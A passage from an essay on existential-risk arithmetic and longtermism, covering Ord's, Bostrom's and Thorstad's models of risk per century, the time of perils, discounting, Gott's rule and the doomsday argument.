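Ord's formulas also show how much progress would be worth giving up for safety. If humanity spends most of its future at a level far above today's, v̄ and v₁ − v₀ are about equal, so an advancement is better than reducing risk only if *d* ÷ τ is greater than *p*. In a million-year future, bringing all progress forward by a year is worth about as much as raising the chance of survival by one part in a million. Ord thinks raising the chance of survival would be much easier, since advancing everything by a year might take as much work as everyone alive does in a year. By the same formula, raising the chance of survival by 1 per cent is worth 10,000 years of progress if humanity lasts a million years, and 10 million years of progress if it lasts a billion.

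Bostrom had already made such a comparison in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), an article about how much value humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. The loss is huge in absolute terms, but galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically affect would last years or decades. He calculated that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In his 2013 article, he describes a delay of several million years as "brief".

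In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates that each year of delay loses about one part in five billion of what humanity could reach, because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of range. At that rate, losing 1 per cent would take 50 million years. An Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo (2023) cites a 2013 estimate by the researcher Paul Christiano that the loss is no more than about one part in 10 billion per year, which would raise the time to 100 million years. Bostrom's figure of 10 million years for a 1 per cent loss implies a rate of one part in a billion per year. These differences don't matter in practice, because nobody is proposing a delay of even a million years.

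A more serious problem is that waiting may be dangerous. If existential risk from other sources were 1 in 10,000 per year, a delay of about a century would add roughly one percentage point of risk, cancelling the one-point reduction it was meant to achieve. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites an economic model in which faster growth makes humanity safer in the long run, even if it adds to the danger at first, because richer societies spend more on safety. Someone who accepts the argument for safety could therefore still favour speed in some areas, such as defensive technology.

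Long delays are also much less attractive to people alive now, who would not live to see the benefits. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only their interests in asking when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He supposes that the average person has 40 years left without it, and would have 1,400 if it kept death rates at those of healthy 20-year-olds. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the risk that it kills everyone. On these numbers, any risk below 97 per cent would be acceptable. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 per cent. When Bostrom allows for safety research to reduce the risk over time, the best delay is usually less than ten years, though it can be much longer if the initial risk is very high and research is slow. He leaves the interests of future generations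 for later work, but including them could justify a delay of millions of years instead of a few.

### Whether extra lives have value

Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives therefore matter most to someone who thinks it is good to bring happy people into existence. Many philosophers doubt this. On a person-affecting view, we should make people's lives good but have no reason to create more good lives. Extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed, but the length of the lost future would make it little or no worse. Others give bad lives more weight than good ones, or expect future lives to be bad overall, and may conclude that extinction would be less bad than survival.

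Greaves and colleagues reply that people with these views should still be longtermists. They compare the world to a golf ball that the wind blows around a green until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is one such hole. Others might be AI systems with bad values gaining lasting control over human affairs, or a warmer climate leaving every later generation worse off. People who see no value in creating extra lives can still want to protect whoever will exist anyway. This is a good defence of longtermism because it gives such people a reason to improve the long future, but it doesn't show that they should try to prevent extinction.

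Bostrom offers other reasons to prevent extinction. The philosopher Robert Adams sees humanity's future as a vast shared project that includes the search for knowledge, the growth of cultural traditions and the hope of a more just society, and he thinks we owe it some loyalty. We may also have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. These reasons do not depend on the value of extra happy people, but they depend much less on how long the future could be. A duty to pass on an inheritance seems about as strong whether humanity could last a million more years or a billion. The philosopher James Lenman has argued that it hardly matters when humanity dies out, as long as it is not too soon.

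Duration matters more in Bostrom's argument from moral uncertainty. We may be badly wrong about what is valuable, and extinction would remove any chance of finding out and acting on what we learn. A longer future would give us more time to do both. This argument would persuade someone who is unsure about the value of future lives, but it would be less persuasive to someone who expects later generations to use their power badly.

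### Discounting and small probabilities

Economists usually give future benefits less weight than present ones, and even a low discount rate would defeat the argument from duration. At 1 per cent per year, an endless future with the same value every year would count for only about as much as 100 undiscounted years, or about 1,000 at a rate of 0.1 per cent.

Ord accepts some reasons for discounting money, such as that people will probably be richer later and gain less from each extra pound. But this does not show that their happiness or suffering matters less. Greaves and colleagues give the example of choosing between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from torture in a hundred. If nothing else differs, it seems clear that we should save the two. A 1 per cent annual discount rate would also make one death today as bad as about 21,000 deaths in a thousand years,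 which is very hard to defend.

A better reason to discount later benefits is that humanity may not survive to enjoy them. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction per year. If that rate were correct and constant, humanity would be expected to last only 1,000 years. Ord agrees that such risks matter but prefers to model them directly, because a fixed discount rate cannot account for the possibility that people will reduce them.

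Small probabilities are a harder problem, especially for the largest estimates. Bostrom supposes that his figure for simulated minds, equal to 10⁵² lives, has only a 1 per cent chance of being right. He says that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would still be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. His inputs actually give 10³⁰ lives, ten billion times more than he states. By this reasoning, almost any speculative project with some chance of preventing extinction would be better than a sure way to save everyone alive today from an early death. Many people would see that as a reason to distrust the argument, and Bostrom acknowledges in a note that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems.

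A more modest case avoids such extreme odds. Ord estimates existential risk this century at one in six, and a worldwide effort might cut it by one percentage point. With 10 billion people per century and an expected future of a million years, that reduction would be worth a trillion lives. The asteroid system's figure of one in two million is much smaller, but people take precautions against even smaller risks, for example when they wear a seat belt on a short drive.

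The modest case still depends on the chance of a very long future. Greaves and colleagues' figure of 10¹⁴ people comes entirely from a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity lasts a billion years. Someone who ignores chances that small would need another reason to expect humanity to last even a million years.

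## The case that humanity should expect a much shorter future

Ord's own estimate of existential risk makes it hard to find such a reason. He puts the risk over the next hundred years at one in six, compared with about one in a hundred for the whole twentieth century. He calls these figures best guesses, open to revision. If humanity's power keeps growing faster than its wisdom, he expects the risk to be higher in each later century.

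Other estimates vary widely. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for human extinction by 2100. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on a later forecasting tournament, in which specialists put the figure at 6 per cent and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 1 per cent. These estimates cover only extinction, while Ord's includes other existential catastrophes, which explains part of the gap.

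### What a constant risk implies

Suppose that the per-century risk is always *r*, and that every existential catastrophe is an extinction. The chance of surviving the next *i* centuries is then (1 − *r*)^*i*, and adding up these chances gives the expected number of further centuries:

(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + … = (1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk stays at one in six per century, humanity can expect to last five more centuries, and its chance of lasting another 10,000 years is about 1 in 83 million. At the superforecasters' estimate of 1 per cent per century, it can expect 99 more centuries, and at the specialists' 6 per cent, about 16.

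Suppose people could remove all the risk in this century but none in later ones. Humanity would be certain to survive this century and could then expect (1 − *r*)/*r* more, so the gain is exactly one century. If the risk is one in six per century, the expected number of centuries rises from five to six. If it is 1 per cent, the number rises from 99 to 100. If the Earth or the stars limit humanity to *n* centuries, the gain is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is slightly less than one. A longer potential duration therefore adds almost nothing to the value of making this century safe.

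Thorstad (2022) credits this model to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. He uses it to argue that people who think existential risk is high should see less value in reducing it, because humanity would probably not last long anyway. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds 0.01/*r* centuries to humanity's expected future, which is one century if *r* is 1 per cent but only 0.06 centuries if *r* is one in six. With 10 billion people per century, 0.06 centuries is 600 million lives, compared with a trillion lives for the same cut when the expected future was a million years. That would still be an enormous benefit, but most of those people would live within the next thousand years.

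Later centuries might be better or more populous than this one. In a revised version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth for one century. If the value of a century grows in proportion to time, the cut is worth half as much as the present century. If value grows with the cube of time, as it might if people spread through space in every direction, the cut is worth about 60 present centuries. If the risk were 0.02 per cent, the same proportional cut would be worth 75 billion present centuries under cubic growth. Growth can therefore make reducing risk astronomically valuable, but mainly for people who already think the risk is low.

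Permanently reducing risk helps less than one might expect. Cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth in every future century would add only five-ninths of the value of the present century, and cutting it by nine-tenths would add the value of 45 centuries.

### Bostrom's sum and the price of biosecurity

Thorstad applies the same reasoning to Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), which the journal *Ethics* published as *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024). Bostrom treated a reduction in risk of 10⁻⁸ as a 10⁻⁸ chance of saving all those lives. Thorstad points out that this works only for the cumulative risk over all 10 million centuries. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, the per-century risk must satisfy

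(1 − *r*)^10,000,000 ≥ 10⁻⁸

which requires *r* to be below about 1.8 in a million. (The working paper prints 1.6.) This is some 90,000 times lower than one in six. If the risk stayed at one in six and people cut it by 10⁻⁸ in this century alone, the expected gain with Bostrom's billion people would be 60 lives, compared with the 100 million he calculated.

Thorstad also reworks a model from *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), in which Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie imagined spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1 per cent of its current level. If humanity would otherwise continue for a million years with 10 billion people, extinction would mean losing 10¹⁶ life-years. They estimated the biological risk in three ways and concluded that saving a life-year would probably cost between 10 cents and tens of dollars.

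That calculation leaves out every other cause of extinction. If biological risk is *b* and total risk is *r*, Thorstad finds that cutting *b* by 1 per cent in every century adds about 10¹² × 0.01*b*/*r*² life-years, where 10¹² is the number of life-years in a century. Cutting *b* by the same amount only in this century adds 10¹² × 0.01*b*/*r*. The table shows the cost in dollars per life-year.

| Biological risk per century | Original model | Total risk 20%, cut in every century | Total risk 20%, cut this century only | Total risk 1%, cut this century only |
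|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–2% | 0.125–0.50 | 50–200 | 250–1,000 | 25–50 |
| 0.005–0.014% | 18–50 | 7,100–20,000 | 35,000–100,000 | 1,800–5,000 |
| 0.00016–0.008% | 31–1,600 | 12,500–625,000 | 60,000–3.1 million | 3,000–150,000 |

The working paper reports $5.00, but its inputs give $0.50. It also reports $13, but the inputs give $25 once biological risk is capped at the total of 1 per cent.

Thorstad compares these costs with about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities. If the spending affects only this century, biosecurity costs less per life-year than those charities only when biological threats make up more than a quarter of the total risk. In the table, this happens only where biological risk is high and total risk is low. But the model counts only extinctions. As Millett and Snyder-Beattie note, much of the spending would also help against smaller disasters, which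 could justify it without considering the far future.

Thorstad also objects that these calculations assume large populations. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, compared with more than 5 in 1965, and most demographers expect the world's population to start shrinking by about 2100. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman. Each generation would then be about a fifth smaller than the last, so only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, and humanity would die out within a few thousand years even without a catastrophe.

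Groups that have many children might eventually reverse the decline. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that children only partly inherit their parents' attitudes to family size. These are good reasons to doubt a quick reversal, but the projection holds only if fertility stays low for thousands of years. If the population levelled off at 100 million, a trillion people would live over the next million years.

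### Whether the danger will pass

The most important reply to Thorstad is that risk may not be constant. Ord thinks humanity is living through a "time of perils", a phrase he takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. He argues that a risk of one in six per century can't continue for many centuries, because humanity will either reduce it or destroy itself. He expects humanity to reduce it, since people cause the greatest risks and can therefore address them.

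A short period of danger followed by lasting safety would change the arithmetic completely. Suppose the risk is one in six for three centuries and one in a million per century after that:

- The chance of surviving the three dangerous centuries is (5/6)³, or about 0.579.
- A humanity that survives them can expect about a million more centuries, so the expected total is about 580,000.
- Removing the first century's risk raises the chance of survival to (5/6)², or about 0.694, which adds about 116,000 centuries.

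If the dangerous period is brief and the later risk is tiny, removing the first century's risk adds 11.6 million years to humanity's expected future instead of 100. The gain is much smaller if either assumption fails. It would be only about 2,300 years if the dangerous period lasted 50 centuries, and about 11,600 years if the period lasted three centuries but the later risk was one in a thousand per century.

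Ord's argument that high risk can't last supports the view that the period of danger will be short, but it doesn't show how low the risk would be afterwards. A fall from one in six to one in a hundred per century would be a great achievement, but it would still leave humanity with an expected future of only about 10,000 years. Thorstad adds that technology created most of the danger and will keep advancing, so we might expect risk to rise. He considers three reasons to expect it to fall instead.

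One argument that risk will fall is that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad complains that Ord and Sagan say little about how this would happen or how much it would help. Greater unity between countries, for example, would make governments care about more of the people at risk. But even for a country with only 5 per cent of the world's population, uniting the world would multiply the number of people its government cares about by only 20, whereas the example above requires risk to fall by a factor of more than 160,000.

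A more developed argument is that economic growth leads people to value extra consumption less and survival more. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020), risk can fall towards zero if societies respond by spending optimally on safety. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for a time of perils, but doubts two of its assumptions. In the model, risk comes from consumption, whereas the dangers that most worry Ord come from new technology. Countries may also spend far less than the optimum, because each would prefer the others to pay and most of the benefit goes to people not yet born.

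The last reason is that humanity might spread to other planets, so that no single disaster could reach everyone. This would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk at only about 1 in 10,000 this century. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would survive a hostile superintelligence or an engineered disease that had killed everyone on Earth. Colonies around distant stars would be safer but are unlikely to exist within a few centuries.

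In his 2022 paper, Thorstad calls the time of perils "probably false", but in the revised version he concludes only that the arguments for it are inconclusive. The weaker conclusion is better supported, partly because he sets aside the possibility that advanced AI will make humanity safe. It also leaves room for a substantial chance that he is wrong.

### Uncertainty about the level of risk

Nobody knows the true value of *r*, and even a small chance that it is very low greatly raises the average length of future humanity can expect. If there is a 1 per cent chance that *r* is one in a million and a 99 per cent chance that it is one in six, the average is about 10,000 more centuries, almost all of which comes from the 1 per cent chance.

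*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) examines the mathematics of why some things, such as books in print, tend to have longer futures the longer they have already lasted. This effect can arise even if the yearly chance of ending never changes, as long as nobody knows what that chance is, because each year of survival is evidence that the chance is low.

Suppose that per-century risk is equally likely to be anything from zero to one in three, so that it averages one in six. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is then close to 3/(*n* + 1) when *n* is large. For 10,000 years this is 3 per cent, compared with 1 in 83 million if the risk were certainly one in six. But the expected duration, with a limit of a billion years, is only about 46 centuries, because risks as low as one in a million make up such a small part of the range. Expecting the 10,000 centuries in the previous example therefore requires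 a specific reason to give very low risks as much as a 1 per cent chance, beyond general uncertainty about *r*.

Ord also shows that the effect fades if risk can't fall below some minimum, and disappears if risk grows exponentially. Steady technological progress might produce either pattern of risk.

Uncertainty about a constant risk also raises the value of prevention much less than it raises expected duration. Removing this century's risk gains at most one century whatever the value of *r*, so the average gain is also at most one century. If humanity lasts for millions of years because *r* is one in a million, there was almost no risk to remove this century. Prevention has enormous value only if risk might be high now and very low later. A 1 per cent chance of the three-century time of perils described above would make removing this century's risk worth about 1,160 centuries.

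The blogger Bentham's Bulldog replies to Thorstad this way in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025). He supposes a 10 per cent chance that humanity could in principle reach a state of almost no risk, perhaps with the help of advanced AI, and a 10 per cent chance that nothing else would destroy it first. Together, these reduce the value of preventing a catastrophe to a hundredth of what it would be if lasting safety were guaranteed. He argues that falling populations might reduce it by another factor of a hundred, but that this is trivial beside Bostrom's 10⁵² possible lives.

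This is a strong reply to anyone who treats a long future as practically impossible, but it is most convincing with the very large, speculative totals. Thorstad stresses that his corrections combine, and two corrections of a factor of 100 each would reduce Greaves and colleagues' 10¹⁴ expected lives to 10¹⁰, about one century's worth of people. A commenter on the post also noted that the argument for prevention now requires believing that some technology could almost eliminate risk, which many people who worry about dangerous technology do not believe.

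### Estimates from our place in history

Some researchers have tried to estimate humanity's lifespan without assessing any particular danger. The astrophysicist Richard Gott had the idea while visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969. He assumed he was seeing the wall at a random point in its existence. On that basis he predicted that it would last another 2.66 to 24 years, and it fell 20 years later.

Gott applied this method to *Homo sapiens* in 1993. If we live at a random point in our species' history, there is a 95 per cent chance that we are in the middle 95 per cent of it. In that case, at least one-fortieth of the history has passed and at least one-fortieth remains, so the time left is between 1/39 and 39 times our species' current age. For a species 200,000 years old, that is between about 5,100 years and 7.8 million years.

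Gott's rule also gives humanity an even chance of lasting another 200,000 years and a 1 in 5,000 chance of lasting another billion. If humanity's future is capped at a billion years, its average length under the rule is about 1.7 million years, longer than a typical mammal species lasts. This is still a far longer future than a constant risk of one in six implies.

Gott tested the rule on 44 Broadway plays that were running when his paper appeared. According to Ord, 42 had closed by 2016, all within the predicted ranges. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), the physicist Carlton Caves argues that such successes prove little because the ranges are so wide. For example, Gott's rule predicted that the journal *Nature*, then 123 years old, would continue for between 3.15 and 4,800 more years.

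Ord adds that a rule can be right as often as claimed and still be a poor guide. If we guessed every year that each person would live as long again as they already had, half our guesses would be too low and half too high, but we would still be wrong to expect a 90-year-old to reach 180. Gott's rule is most useful when age is all we know, but we know a good deal about the dangers humanity faces. Its estimate also depends on which period we apply it to. If we apply it to the roughly 80 years for which humanity has had nuclear weapons, it predicts that this period will last between about 2 and 3,100 more years.

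The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed the doomsday argument, which measures humanity's lifespan in people born instead of years. About 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose that humanity will produce either 200 billion people in total or 200 trillion. If you are equally likely to be any of these people, your chance of being roughly the 100 billionth is a thousand times higher in the smaller population. Someone who began 99 per cent confident in the larger total should therefore become 91 per cent confident in the smaller one.

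The same reasoning applies without choosing between two totals. There is a 95 per cent chance that you are not among the first 5 per cent of all people who will ever live. If so, at most 1.9 trillion people remain to be born, and at 10 billion births per century, they would all have lived within 19,000 years. This limit is much shorter than Gott's because far more people are alive now than in most of the past.

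It isn't clear who belongs in the count. Including earlier hominins or future digital minds would change the answer, and the argument gives no way to decide whether to include them. A deeper objection is that you are more likely to exist at all if the total population is larger. Philosophers call this the self-indication assumption. In the example, it makes the total of 200 trillion a thousand times more likely, which exactly cancels the shift towards 200 billion and restores the original 99 per cent confidence.

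The assumption has its own strange consequence. If a larger population always makes your existence more likely, then your existence is infinitely strong evidence that the universe contains infinitely many people. Bentham's Bulldog, who discusses this consequence in an appendix to *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, accepts the assumption anyway. Many philosophers see the consequence as a reason to reject the assumption, so they need another answer to the doomsday argument.
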